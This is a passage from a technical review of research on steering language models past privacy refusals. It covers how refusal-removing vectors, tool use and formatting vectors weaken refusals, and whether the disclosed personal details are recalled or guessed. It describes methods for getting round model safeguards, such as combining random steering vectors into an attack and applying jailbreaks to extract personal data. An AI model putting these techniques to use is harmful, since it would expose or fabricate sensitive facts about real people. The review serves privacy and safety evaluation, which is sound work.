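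The autoencoders were trained on the base model, before any chat training. Ferrando and colleagues infer that the model could already distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and that chat training then used this ability to produce refusals. The "unknown" feature also reduced later heads' attention to the name. Those heads normally retrieve facts about the name, so the feature affects recall as well as refusal.

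Dagny Worrell has one web page, so her name would probably activate the "unknown" feature. The model would then have two reasons to refuse a request for her phone number, that the number is private and that she is unfamiliar. A vector that weakens only the privacy reason might leave the model saying that it doesn't know. A vector that also weakens the second reason, or strengthens the "known" feature, is likely to make the model give a number whether or not it has one stored. This familiarity signal may be part of what Nakka and colleagues' probes detected. If steering weakened it, that would fit the rise in invented answers that Galeone and colleagues saw.

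Steering may also lead a model to guess about famous people. Ferrando and colleagues count an item as known if the model gets just two facts about it right, so a model can recognise a name without having stored the fact in question. It might have stored every programme that Corin Aldbury, the invented television chef, has presented, but nothing about his sexual orientation. His name would activate the "known" feature, making the model less likely to refuse for lack of information, and once steering removes the privacy refusal, it may guess. This is a prediction, because none of Ferrando and colleagues' questions asked for sensitive information and they chose no private individuals.

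### When the private detail is in the conversation

Some privacy refusals don't involve stored knowledge, because the user has already supplied the information. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) studied this case in a smaller part of *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, which is mainly about harmful requests. They gave eight open-weight models 250 scenarios in which a user asks the assistant to send a third party's private information to someone. The models had standing instructions not to disclose private information to unauthorised recipients. In one condition they had to reply in prose, and in the other they had a working communication tool and an instruction to use it.

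| Model | Refused in conversation | Refused with a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 86.4% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 84.0% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 96.4% | 22.0% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 67.6% | 22.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 81.6% | 70.8% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 56.4% | 48.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 34.0% | 29.6% |

The refusal rate fell in every model, though the drop in gpt-oss-20b was small enough to be due to chance. In Llama 3.1 8B and both Qwen models, privacy refusals almost disappeared without any direct intervention on activations.

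The models still had the information that distinguishes a private request from an acceptable one. With and without a tool, a single direction in the activations separated the two kinds of request almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.965. This was easier than it sounds, because the acceptable requests explicitly asked for an update with no private or confidential content, and the direction could reflect that wording. But the wording was present in both conditions, so its loss cannot explain the fall in refusals.

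The separating direction also changed with the setting. Directions from different halves of the data within one condition had a cosine similarity of at least 0.97, but the similarity between conversation and tool use was 0.19 to 0.67. It was highest in the two Gemma models, whose refusal rates also fell relatively little. A vector or defence built from conversational refusals may therefore work less well on a model that is sending emails.

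A privacy refusal seems to involve at least two steps: recognising that the request is private and turning this into a refusal. Rodríguez and colleagues cite Zhao and colleagues, who separated the same two steps for harmful requests. Steering the second step could make a model answer even though its activations still mark the request as private.

In their main experiments, on harmful requests, Rodríguez and colleagues also removed the refusal direction gradually. Wherever refusals broke down in both settings, they broke down first in tool use. The researchers did not repeat this test on the privacy scenarios, so their study's direct evidence on privacy concerns how refusals vary with context, not how easily steering removes them.

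### Losing refusals as a side effect

Refusals can also weaken when nobody is trying to remove them. *The Rogue Scalpel* found that steering with harmless features from a sparse autoencoder was about as likely to make a model comply with harmful requests as steering with the random vectors mentioned earlier. The researchers also built a deliberate attack by combining 20 random vectors that each got past the refusal of one particular request. The combination substantially raised compliance with requests they had not used to choose the vectors.

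Random vectors of this size seem more likely to work by disrupting the model's computation in a way that refusals are sensitive to than by happening to point along the refusal direction. In a space with d dimensions, the cosine similarity between a random direction and any fixed one is typically about 1/√d. For activations of 4,096 numbers that is 1/64, so adding a random vector typically moves the activation along the refusal direction by less than 2% of the vector's length.

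Overlap with the refusal direction matters more for vectors built for a purpose. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) audited vectors built from contrasting examples to change various behaviours. Depending on the behaviour, steering raised the success rate of jailbreak attacks by up to 57% or lowered it by up to 50%. The researchers attribute these shifts to overlap between the vectors and the part of the activation space that handles refusal. However, they report that removing the refusal component from the vectors restored only part of the lost safety, so overlap was not the whole cause. The shifts were greater in larger models, and steering also made the models refuse more harmless requests.

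A developer could cause this kind of damage with ordinary product changes. *Steering Externalities* (2026) tested vectors meant to stop a model from refusing innocuous requests, or to make it produce structured output such as JSON, and found that they increased the risk of jailbreaks.

These studies measured refusals of harmful requests, so their figures don't show how much steering would reduce privacy refusals. The two kinds of refusal probably share features, so some reduction is likely, but its size could be quite different. A company that adds a formatting vector to an open-weight model could check by asking the model the same questions about invented and consenting people with and without the vector.

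## How much of the disclosed information is true

A steered model that names someone's sexual orientation may name the wrong one. Nakka and colleagues therefore had another language model judge whether the disclosures were true. In the revised version of their paper, they used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. It could label a reply factual, invented, wrong but plausible (such as "gay" for a woman who is a lesbian), or speculative if it only said what someone might be.

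In the revised results, a person counts as a true disclosure if the judge labelled the model's reply factual under at least one of the 66 steering settings.

| Model | People tested | Orientation disclosed at least once | Judged factual at least once | As a share of people with a disclosure | As a share of everyone tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 769 | 628 | 505 | 80% | 66% |
| Qwen 7B | 301 | 289 | 260 | 90% | 86% |
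| GLM 9B | 264 | 212 | 146 | 69% | 55% |

The last column is lower because it includes people for whom steering never produced a disclosure. It is the better measure of how likely the method was to produce a true answer about a given person on the list.

The first version of the paper gives figures only for the setting at which Llama 2 7B disclosed most often. Of 589 disclosures, the judge labelled 339 factual (58%) and 224 invented (38%). The other 26 were speculative or wrong but plausible. Someone who steered the model once and believed every answer would have accepted about two false claims for every three true ones. The 339 true answers cover 41% of the 830 people tested, compared with 66% in the revised version. The two versions used different lists of people, and the first calls its judge GPT-4, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But much of the gap probably arises because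 the revised version counts answers from 66 settings instead of one.

### Details nobody asked for

The question asked for one fact, but the steered models often wrote a short biography. The examples that Nakka and colleagues print, with the names removed, include spouses, how long couples had been together, children, the year someone came out, birthplaces, the sort of household someone grew up in, and careers from early jobs onwards. According to the judge, some of these details were true and others were not. In one reply, Llama 2 7B named the wrong spouse.

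When a steered model names someone's partner, it brings in a third party nobody asked about. Suppose it answers the question about Corin Aldbury, the invented television chef, by naming his husband, a primary school teacher who has never given an interview. The answer discloses the sexual orientation of both men, and the husband is a private individual. If the model makes up the husband's name, it may attach a false claim to a stranger with that name. The factuality rates cover only the people in the questions, so they don't measure either harm.

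The extra details also affect the rates, because the judge assessed each reply as a whole. It labelled the reply with the wrong spouse a hallucination, on the grounds that the mistake discredited the claim about orientation too. By that standard, a reply that correctly calls Corin Aldbury gay but names the wrong husband would count as false. A lenient judge could make the opposite mistake and pass a reply with the right orientation and an invented childhood. The rates therefore depend on both whether the orientation was right and whether the rest of the reply looked right, and it is hard to tell which way this biases them.

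### Who chose the people, and who checked the answers

Nakka and colleagues asked for public figures whose information about the attribute was likely to be publicly available, so they tested steering on people a model was unusually likely to be right about. The true disclosures also exposed little hidden information, because a user could have found most of these answers with a web search.

The judge was the same model that had supplied the names, orientations and supporting evidence, and it had no web access. If gossip sites had repeated a false rumour about Corin Aldbury for years, that model might list him with the rumoured orientation, the steered model might repeat the rumour, and the judge might then confirm it. Both models were trained on similar web text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources.

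The judge's instructions, as printed in the paper, contain the question and the reply but no reference answer, which is a known weakness. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) found in *No Free Labels* that a model's ability to grade answers to a question depends strongly on whether it can answer the question itself. A judge can agree well with human graders overall and still do badly on the questions it could not have answered. They recommend giving the judge a correct answer written by a person. A weaker judge with good reference answers agreed with human graders better than a stronger judge with references written by a model.

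GPT-4o-mini, the judge, has fairly limited factual knowledge. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reports that GPT-4o-mini answered fewer of SimpleQA's short factual questions correctly than the larger GPT-4o when neither could browse the web. According to The Decoder, GPT-4o-mini scored 8.6% and GPT-4o scored 38.2%. Those questions were deliberately hard, and questions about a celebrity's sexual orientation are usually much easier, so 8.6% is not an estimate of how often the judge was right here. The low score does suggest that the judge was less reliable on the more obscure people on the list.

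The size of the judge's errors matters a good deal. If m is the share of disclosures that the judge labels factual, t the share of true answers that it accepts, and f the share of false answers that it wrongly accepts, then the true share is on average

p = (m − f) / (t − f)

This is the earlier formula for a judge's measured rate, solved for p. In the single setting from the first version, m was 339/589, or 0.576. If the judge accepts 95% of true answers and 10% of false ones, the true share is 56%, close to the reported figure. If it still accepts 95% of true answers but accepts 40% of false ones, the true share is 32%.

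Checking a random sample of replies by hand, including some that the judge had rejected, would give estimates of t and f. Nakka and colleagues checked replies by hand only until they had confirmed ten cases, and they did not report how many had failed, so their check shows that true disclosures happened but gives almost no information about how often. If the first ten replies they checked were all true, the share of true replies is probably above 74%, since a lower share would produce ten successes in a row less than 5% of the time. If they went through 40 replies to find ten, the best estimate is 25%.

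### Right answers without knowledge

Base-rate guesses are often right about sexual orientation, which has only a few common values. If 70% of the people on a list are straight, a program that always answers "straight" will score about 70%. A factuality rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how a constant answer would score on the same people. For the same reason, *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg et al., 2026) argues that producing true text is evidence of memorisation only if the model is much less likely to produce comparable text that was absent from its training data.

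Race raises the same problem. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.0 Flash, a Google model, correctly identified the race of 90.4% of 1,000 local elected officials in the United States when given their names and cities. Answering "White" every time would have scored about 65%. The model may have inferred the rest from names and places, or it may have recalled particular officials from campaign sites and local news, which the paper treats as a real concern. Even a very high score on public figures does not show whether the model inferred their race or recalled it.

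A guess is far less likely to be right about a phone number than about sexual orientation. In *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small open-weight model, wrote an average of 1,632 different email-like strings per run, of which 27 matched addresses in its training data. For phone numbers, 15 of 939 matched. Fewer than 2% of the strings of each type were therefore real, although all of them had the right format. The researchers did not steer this model, and they counted matches with the training data instead of asking about a given person, so the figures don't predict what steering would do. They do make it unsafe to assume that a 66% factuality rate for sexual orientation also applies to phone numbers.

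The extra details are some evidence that the model isn't only guessing. A model can guess that a chef is straight much more easily than it can guess his wife's name or the year of their wedding. When a steered reply contains several true details like these, the model plausibly recalled at least some of them. Nakka and colleagues print a few such replies, which the judge had labelled factual. But they chose these as illustrations, so the examples cannot show what share of the 505 people had similar replies.

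### What repeated tries add

Counting a person if the model is right under any of 66 settings also gives a guess many chances to succeed. The earlier formula for repeated tries applies here too. If g is the probability that a single reply is right by luck, n independent tries give at least one right answer with probability

1 − (1 − g)ⁿ

If each of n independent tries has probability g of being right, the probability of at least one right answer is 1 − (1 − g)ⁿ. With g = 0.1 and n = 10, this is about 65%, roughly what the 66 settings achieved on Llama 2 7B. With 66 tries, it would be 99.9%.

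The real settings were not independent. They differed only in steering strength and in the number of attention heads steered, and each larger set of heads contained all the smaller sets. If a model's output describes Corin Aldbury as straight at one strength, its output at the next strength usually will too.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that a model is right about the same one person in ten at every setting and wrong about the other nine. Each setting then has a success rate of 10%, and so do all 66 together, because the extra tries only repeat the first. The real experiment lies somewhere between this case and full independence between settings.

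At the best single setting in the first version, the judge found a true answer for 41% of the people tested. Two independent tries at that rate would give 1 − 0.59², or 65%, which is about the share that the revised version reports for all 66 settings. This comparison is loose, because the two versions differ and most of the other settings were probably weaker than the best one. Still, it suggests that the settings succeeded on many of the same people and that repetition added roughly a third of the successes. Luck is most likely to have played a part in those added successes, since they came from people about whom the best setting had not given a true answer.

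The problem is worse when a question has few possible answers. If a steered model calls Corin Aldbury straight at some settings and gay at others, and he is one or the other, at least one reply is correct. He is then counted among the 505, provided the judge recognises the correct reply. But the model has also said something false about him, so the share of people about whom it gave at least one false answer would be a useful companion to the published figures. For a user, the accuracy of each person's most frequent answer would be more useful, because it is closer to what someone who had run all 66 settings would end up believing.

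### Whether one true answer is a breach

Nakka and colleagues defend the any-setting count by arguing that privacy should be judged by the worst case. In their view, a model that reveals a true and sensitive fact about someone even once has breached that person's privacy, however many wrong answers it gives at other settings. They cite *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, in which Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argue against judging privacy attacks by their average success.

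Carlini and colleagues studied membership inference, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a particular example was in a model's training data. They compare two imaginary attacks. Attack A is always right about a known 0.1% of people and no better than a coin toss for the rest. Attack B is right 50.05% of the time for everybody. The average success of attack A is

0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.5 = 0.5005

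which is exactly the same as that of attack B. Yet attack A exposes some people with certainty, while attack B reveals practically nothing about anyone. An average would hide the difference.

However, the argument requires an attack to be reliable, and the any-setting count doesn't meet that condition. Carlini and colleagues count an attack as successful if it can reliably expose even a few people, and they reject attacks that reach a high total unreliably. One simple attack they tested on an image classifier was right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time on the 1% of examples it rated most likely to be in the training data, so an attacker could not have trusted its results for anyone. Someone with 66 replies about Corin Aldbury, some of which contradict each other, may likewise be unable to tell which to trust.

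Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) point out in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* that an attacker can often check a phone number or credit card number by other means, so finding it after several attempts can be as useful as finding it on the first. If one of 66 replies contains Dagny Worrell's private mobile number, a stranger can find it by calling a few dozen numbers instead of billions.

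This works much less well for sexual orientation. A stranger can write down every common orientation without a model, and the true one will be on the list. The replies add information only if the model favours the true answer, and by how much depends on its mistakes. Suppose that a tenth of the people in some group are gay, and that a steered model says "gay" about 80% of those who are and 30% of those who are straight. The probability that someone whom it calls gay really is gay is then

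(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.08 / 0.35 ≈ 23%

so more than three quarters of such claims would be false. If the model made the mistake for only 2% of straight people, the figure would rise to 82%. An overall factuality rate can't distinguish these situations, because it mixes errors about gay people with errors about straight people. And for a private person, a user would usually have no decent way to check.

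The worst-case argument supports a narrower claim: if a developer promises that a model will never state a person's orientation, one confirmed case breaks the promise. Nakka and colleagues confirmed ten. The promise is broken even if the facts were public, provided it follows a rule like OpenAI's from 2025, which covered sensitive information available online. The argument doesn't show how many people are at risk, whether the model had memorised the answer, or whether a user could have recognised it as true. It also leaves out false answers, although someone wrongly labelled as gay in a country that punishes homosexuality is in as much danger as someone correctly labelled.

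### Private people, other attributes and newer models

Nakka and colleagues tested one attribute of public figures on models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters, and they list the single attribute as a limitation. Health, finances and home addresses remain untested, as do private individuals and large recent models.

The results for any of these are hard to predict. Larger models tend to memorise more, so steering might get more true answers from them. They may also be better at detecting when they have no information about someone. If asked for the home address of someone as obscure as Dagny Worrell, a steered model of this size would probably invent one.

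Other researchers do not appear to have repeated the factuality test. *Discovering Universal Activation Directions for PII Leakage in Language Models* (2026) also uses steering, but to make models produce more personal information in general rather than to get past a refusal.

*PrivacyEvalClaw* (Nakka, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest follow-up, with the same lead author and a far wider range of information. The requests concerned 50 people, most of them from a public archive of company emails, and covered 70 attributes, including bank details, passport numbers, home addresses and medical records. The researchers used prompt-based jailbreaks on five models of up to 27 billion weights, two of which other developers had already modified to remove their refusals. This produced 125,000 pairs of prompts and replies.

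The study scored whether a reply disclosed the requested information, without checking whether the information was true. Automated evaluators often disagreed with people even about disclosure. A majority vote of 12 guard models, which are classifiers that screen text for unsafe content, matched human labels only 51% of the time. People labelled 350 replies and judged 218 to be disclosures, so calling every reply a disclosure would have scored 62%. The best single language-model judge reached 80%, and an evaluation system that the researchers built to consult several tools reached 85%. Some of the disagreement came from mistakes, such as one evaluator finding a nine-digit tax number in a reply that contained none, and some came from different ideas of what counts as a disclosure, such as whether to include advice on where to find a private number.

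These problems also apply to the original experiment, which used one model to identify disclosures and then another to label which were true. The wider range of attributes does little to show whether the disclosures are true because, as far as the researchers know, the email archive never contained the personal details they asked for. If a model with its refusals removed gives a bank account number for one of these 50 people, that shows it will answer, but the number is probably made up.

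## How to tell memory from guessing

Checking a model's answer against the facts can expose an invented bank account number, but not a lucky guess. To tell a guess from a memory, researchers change something that should matter only if the model remembers the person, and check whether the answers change. They have removed hints from the question, compared the true value with false ones, asked about people who don't exist, and repeated a test on a model that never saw the information. None of the studies below steered a model past a privacy refusal, but all four controls would work on a steered model.

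### Removing hints from the question

A model can often work out an email address from a name. If it gives Dagny Worrell's address as her first and last name at a popular provider, it may have followed a pattern that fits millions of people. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, measured how much of the answer was already in the prompt. Their overlap score is

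c = (longest run of characters that the answer shares with the prompt) / (length of the answer)

The researchers ignore capitals and punctuation, and count only the digits in phone numbers. For an email address, they score the part before the @ sign and the domain name (without endings such as .com) separately, then average the two scores, weighted by length.

Suppose a prompt consists of Dagny Worrell's name and the word "email", and her address is dagny.worrell@mailbox.example. All 12 letters before the @ sign are in the prompt, and so are four of the seven letters in "mailbox", because "email" contains "mail". The score is (12 + 4) / (12 + 7) = 0.84. If her address were molarbear77@mailbox.example, the longest run before the @ sign that also appears in the prompt would be one character, and the score would be (1 + 4) / (11 + 7) = 0.28. A model that produced the second address is very unlikely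 to have built it from the prompt.

Luo and colleagues tested three multilingual models from the mGPT family, with 560 million to 13 billion weights, on up to 2,000 examples in each of 32 languages. The training text is public, so they knew which addresses and phone numbers the models had seen. The models also had no alignment training, so refusals can't explain the low rates.

In one test, each prompt was the 100 tokens that preceded an email address or phone number in the training text. The largest model reproduced 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers. The email addresses it got right had an average overlap of 0.90 with the prompt, compared with 0.50 for those it missed. For phone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18. Many of the phone numbers it got right followed a nearly identical number, such as a fax number that differed by a digit or two. When the researchers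 counted only email addresses with an overlap below 0.5, the hit rate fell to nearly zero.

In another test, the prompt gave a person's name, sometimes with one other contact detail. The largest model produced the right email address 0.06% of the time and the right phone number less than 0.01% of the time. Of the 172 correct email addresses, 143 were Gmail addresses, most of them close to the person's name. With one of the name-only prompts, the researchers found no correct addresses in any language when the overlap was below 0.36, the average for that test.

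Counting only low-overlap answers can miss addresses that the model memorised but that happen to match the person's name. Luo and colleagues partly dealt with this by testing 16,826 further examples whose email addresses had never appeared in the training data. At every level of overlap, the hit rate for these was almost the same as for addresses in the training data. If the model had been recalling many memorised addresses, its hit rate should have been higher for the ones in the training data.

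There were a few exceptions. The largest model reproduced one email address from a Belarusian page with no measured overlap, and one phone number from an English page with an overlap of 0.20. The model may have memorized these, so some people's details could leak even when the hit rate is near zero.

The overlap score is of little use for sexual orientation, because the word "gay" doesn't depend on the letters in a person's name. A model can still base a guess on the gender, nationality or religion that the name may suggest.

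### Comparing the true value with false ones

A model that guesses from a name alone should favour the same answers for anyone with a similar name. Staufer used this idea to look for memorised facts about 200 people. The experiment used WikiMem, a dataset built from the public database Wikidata, and covered five properties: occupation, language, place of birth, sex or gender, and citizenship. For each person and property, Staufer gave the model sentences in 11 wordings that stated either a true value or one of 100 values sampled from other people, then checked whether the model ranked a true value first.

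Raw probabilities would favour common values, so Staufer adjusted them. If L(h, v) is the negative log-probability of a sentence saying that person h has value v, then the score is

s = [L(h₀, v) − L(h, v)] − average of [L(h₀, v) − L(h′, v)]

Here h₀ is a generic subject such as "this person", and h′ stands for garbled versions of the name, such as "Enaj Doe" for "Jane Doe". The generic subject is there to correct for how common a value is, and the garbled names for what a similar-looking name would suggest. But L(h₀, v) appears in both brackets and cancels out, which leaves

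s = average of L(h′, v) − L(h, v)

The score therefore measures how much more the model expects a value after the real name than after a garbled one.

Suppose that Corin Aldbury, the invented chef, speaks Welsh. A model gives "English" a probability of 0.6 after both his name and garbled versions of it, so English scores log(0.6/0.6) = 0. It gives "Welsh" a probability of 0.05 after his name and 0.005 after the garbled versions, so Welsh scores log(0.05/0.005), or about 2.3. Welsh ranks first, even though the model would answer "English" if asked. The method gives a base-rate guess a score of zero, and it can detect a trace of memory too weak to change what the model writes.

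For Llama 3.1 8B, true values came first 38.8% of the time for the 100 people with a strong web presence, and 22.4% of the time for the 100 with a weak one. With one true value among 101 candidates, a random ranking would put it first about 1% of the time. The chance rate is higher for people with several occupations, and probably for sex or gender, which has few distinct values.

Larger models generally did better, but the gains levelled off. For the lesser-known people, the rate in the Pythia family rose from 4.4% at 410 million weights to 11.7% at 6.9 billion, then fell to 9.5% at 12 billion. Llama 3.1 70B reached 18.7%, which was lower than the 8B version's rate. But the margin by which true values outscored the alternatives kept growing with model size. Staufer suggests that larger models encode facts with more certainty without necessarily memorising more of them.

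These percentages depend heavily on the counting rule. They come from a strict count, which the paper describes in two different ways, as the share of wordings that succeeded and as a requirement that all 11 succeed. Counting a fact as memorised if any wording succeeds gives more than 80% for the well-known people on Llama 3.1 8B. This is similar to counting steering as a success if any of 66 settings works, but chance explains much less of the result here. If each wording had a 1% chance of succeeding, at least one of 11 independent tries would succeed only about 10% of the time.

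The correction for names is probably too weak. "Enaj" carries less information about gender and nationality than "Jane" does, so a model that recognises a Portuguese surname could still rank "Portugal" first for citizenship without having memorised anything about the person. Some of the 22.4% may therefore be guesses. A stricter test would compare each person's name with other real names of the same gender and national origin.

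Chat-trained versions of the models ranked true values higher than the base versions did for every property except sex or gender, where Llama's rate dropped almost to zero. Staufer suggests that safety training may have caused the drop. If so, safety training can change which answer a model ranks highest as well as whether it answers, and using steering to remove a refusal would not necessarily restore the original ranking.

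### Asking about invented and ordinary people

A model can't remember someone who doesn't exist, so its answers about invented people show how it guesses. Staufer and Morehouse (2026), in *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, made up 100 names by recombining common first and last names, and removed any that matched real people. They compared eight models' answers about these names with their answers about 100 famous people, across 50 features from eye colour to net worth.

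Commercial models don't usually reveal the probability of a sentence a user supplies, so the researchers gave each model unfinished sentences that ended in the first two characters of a possible value and asked it to complete the last word. Some of these two-character fragments came from the true value and 20 were random. If most of the completions gave the same value, the model scored high on what the researchers call confidence.

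Confidence was higher for the famous people than for the invented ones, but it didn't guarantee accuracy. Many models repeatedly gave "ambidextrous" for handedness and "+1" for a phone number. The strongest evidence of recall came from famous people's dates of birth, which GPT-4o gave with 83% precision. A model would very rarely guess a full date correctly, even with two digits supplied.

The evidence for ordinary people is weaker. The researchers had 303 European Union residents test GPT-4o on their own names. Each resident chose three features and judged whether the model's top answer for each was right. The top answers were right 45% of the time, and at least 60% of the time for 11 of the 50 features. One of those 11 was sexual orientation, with 51 correct answers out of 61.

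Some of the 11 are clearly guesses. One was the number of people the participant had killed, which the model got right for seven of the eight who asked. None of the eight said this information was online, and models in the study often gave zero by default.

A comparison across features points the same way.

| Feature | Top answer right | Participants who said it was online |
|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 94% | 87% |
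| Sexual orientation | 84% | 44% |
| Native language | 77% | 66% |
| Eye colour | 72% | 33% |
| Academic degree | 17% | 87% |
| Occupation | 7% | 83% |
| Date of birth | 4% | 49% |

GPT-4o did well mainly on features with few common values or with clues in the name. If it had been recalling web pages about these people, it should also have done fairly well on their occupations and degrees. The low score for occupations may be partly due to the method, which tended to cut off multi-word answers. Still, if 90% of the 61 people who asked about their sexual orientation were straight, always answering "straight" would have beaten the model's 84%.

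Names also helped the model guess. Its answers were right 50.3% of the time for participants who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background, and 28.4% for those who thought it didn't. The model was right slightly less often for participants with rare names (45.6%) than for those with common names (50.0%), although a rare name should make recall easier because fewer people share it.

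Staufer and Morehouse argue that simple guessing cannot explain the results. A model that always chose the most common value would do badly on less common ones, yet GPT-4o was fairly accurate when it gave answers such as blue eyes. It was also right more often about details that participants had seen or put online (60.8%) than about other details (32.2%).

The argument about blue eyes rules out a model that gives everyone the same answer, but not one that makes an informed guess. A Swedish name makes blue eyes more likely, and the researchers accept that they can't fully exclude such cues. The method also gave the model part of the answer, since "bl" suggests "blue" for any name. The researchers subtracted the results for an unnamed person, which should offset some of this. The difference between details found online and other details is also hard to interpret, because some, such as gender,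 are both widely published and easy to guess.

As a simple further check, the researchers could swap names between participants. They would use the same fragments but compare each participant's true details with GPT-4o's answers about another participant of the same gender and nationality. If accuracy hardly fell, the model was probably guessing from the name.

Staufer and Morehouse acknowledge that their method can't show whether a correct answer about someone came from text about that person or from patterns across many people. They argue that what matters to the person is that the model attaches the claim to their name. That is a good reason to care about guesses, but it doesn't establish how much the model has memorised.

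### Comparing models that did and did not see the information

The most direct control is to run the same test on two models that differ only in whether their training included the information. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) used this control in *Sleeping Secrets* to test ReGap, a fine-tuning method. Fine-tuning is an alternative to steering that changes a model's weights, but the control would work for either.

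They first trained GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019, on 3,000 pairs of names and email addresses from the Enron archive, a public collection of company emails. They then trained it on unrelated Wikipedia text until it gave only 42 of 100 target addresses when asked. ReGap tries to recover the rest in three steps:

1. The model generates several possible addresses for each name.
2. ReGap keeps the 50 answers to which the model gives the highest probability.
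3. It fine-tunes a small set of added weights on those answers.

Nobody supplies a true address, though some of the generated ones may be correct. After this, the model gave an average of 63 of the 100 target addresses over three runs. The researchers tested six models with up to 4 billion weights, and the gains ranged from 6 to 21 percentage points.

The control was a second GPT-2 Medium, trained in the same way but without the 100 targets. It received the first model's added weights with no further training, and gave 13 of the target addresses before the change and 13 after. The effect of the fine-tuning therefore depended on what the first model had already learned, and wasn't simply an improvement in guessing addresses.

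The 13% also shows how far guessing can go. The researchers had produced the names by splitting up the email addresses, so many answers were easy to derive. If a model remembers a share m of the addresses and guesses the rest as well as the unexposed model does, its accuracy E will be

E = m + (1 − m)U

where U is the accuracy of the unexposed model. Solving for m gives

m = (E − U) / (1 − U)

Before fine-tuning, this is (0.42 − 0.13) / 0.87, or 33%. Afterwards, it is (0.63 − 0.13) / 0.87, or 57%. These are estimates for the whole group and can't show which addresses the model remembered.

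Seeing information in training was not enough for a model to recover it later. In a separate test, Li and colleagues paired invented names with random 12-character strings. A model that had learned 95% of these pairs reproduced only 1% after training on unrelated text, and ReGap barely changed that figure. ReGap seems to have worked when the model could combine a partial memory with a regular pattern to produce the address. It would probably help much less with phone numbers, which don't follow a pattern based on the person's name.

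### Why the estimates differ so much

The four studies give very different impressions of how much models remember.

| Study | Information | People | What counted as a success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Email addresses | People named on web pages | Writing the exact address from a name prompt | 0.06% |
| Staufer | Five basic facts | Lesser-known people in Wikidata | Ranking a true value above 100 others | 22.4% for Llama 3.1 8B |
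| Staufer and Morehouse | 50 features | EU residents | Top answer right, according to the participant | 45% |
| Li and colleagues | Email addresses | People in the fine-tuning data | Writing the exact address | 42%, then 63% after ReGap |

Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the tests. Writing an exact address is harder than ranking a true value above false ones. If a model's first choice for each character were right 70% of the time, independently of the others, it would get a whole 15-character address right only about 0.5% of the time. A model could therefore do well in Staufer's ranking test and still score close to zero in a test like the one on mGPT.

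The largest gap between studies of the same kind of information is between 0.06% and 42%, probably because some models learned the addresses much more intensively than others. Li and colleagues deliberately trained a model on 3,000 pairs, while the mGPT models were trained on an enormous collection of web text with addresses scattered through it. The 42% is therefore weak evidence of how much a model retains from ordinary training.

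ReGap's control shows a weakness in relying on low overlap alone. Most of its target addresses closely resemble the names, so a low-overlap test would exclude many of them, yet the exposed model got 42 right and the unexposed one only 13. The low-overlap rule avoids counting pattern-based guesses as memories, but it can miss real memories that fit a pattern. This probably made little difference for mGPT, which did no better on addresses it had seen than on new ones, but it could matter a great deal in a model that had learned more.

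Luo and colleagues conclude that cues explain previously reported leaks better than memorisation does. Their evidence is strong for contact details in the mGPT family, but it doesn't settle the question for larger recent models or for people with a large web presence. They studied only what the models wrote and note that they did not test white-box attacks, so steering might bring out information that their prompts did not.

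The highest figure for ordinary people, 45%, is the weakest evidence of memory, because guesses from names and common values could account for most of it. WikiMem gives better evidence that models remember some facts about lesser-known people, but everyone in that study had a Wikidata entry. None of these studies supports a high estimate for someone like Dagny Worrell, who has one web page.

### A steering experiment with all four controls

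Researchers could combine the four controls by training two copies of an open-weight chat model on text about invented people. They would train one copy on short biographies that include each person's sexual orientation and phone number, assigned at random, and the other on the same amount of text about different invented people. After checking that both copies still refuse to answer personal questions, they would build a steering vector using a separate group of people and apply it to both copies at a strength fixed in advance.

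With random assignment, a name gives no clue to the answer. If half of the invented people are gay and half are straight, always giving the same orientation scores 50%. The main measurement would be each steered copy's correct answers as a share of all the people it was asked about. If the exposed copy got 70% right and the unexposed copy 45%, the formula above would put the share remembered at 0.25 / 0.55, or about 45%. The published results for steered answers about public figures have no unexposed model for comparison, so nobody can split their factuality rates into memory and guessing this way.

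The researchers would also record the probabilities of true and false answers before and after steering. Suppose that the exposed copy initially gives a refusal a probability of 98%, "gay" 1.5% and "straight" 0.5%. If steering removes only the refusal, the two answers rise to 75% and 25%, keeping their ratio at three to one. If the ratio shifted towards the true answer in the exposed copy only, steering would have improved recall as well. If it shifted towards "gay" in both copies, regardless of whom the question was about, the vector would have added a bias.

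Testing a third group of invented people, absent from both sets of biographies, would measure how often steering produces an answer when the model has no stored information about the person. If the model named an orientation for 90% of them, a high disclosure rate for real people would be weak evidence that it had stored their orientations. A lower rate for this group would not prove that the model had stored the answers for the others, since features that respond to familiar names can affect whether a model answers.

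Consenting adults could check the steered model's answers about themselves, with the name swap described above as a control for guessing. This would test what the model learned about real people in its original training, which invented biographies can't do. Phone numbers would be more informative than sexual orientation because they are much harder to guess.

Deliberate training may also store facts more firmly than a passing mention on the web does. The researchers could vary how often each biography appears, from once to a hundred times, and calculate the share remembered at each level. That would roughly show how many times a page like Dagny Worrell's must appear in the training data before steering can recover her phone number.

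## Vectors that raise leakage in models without refusals

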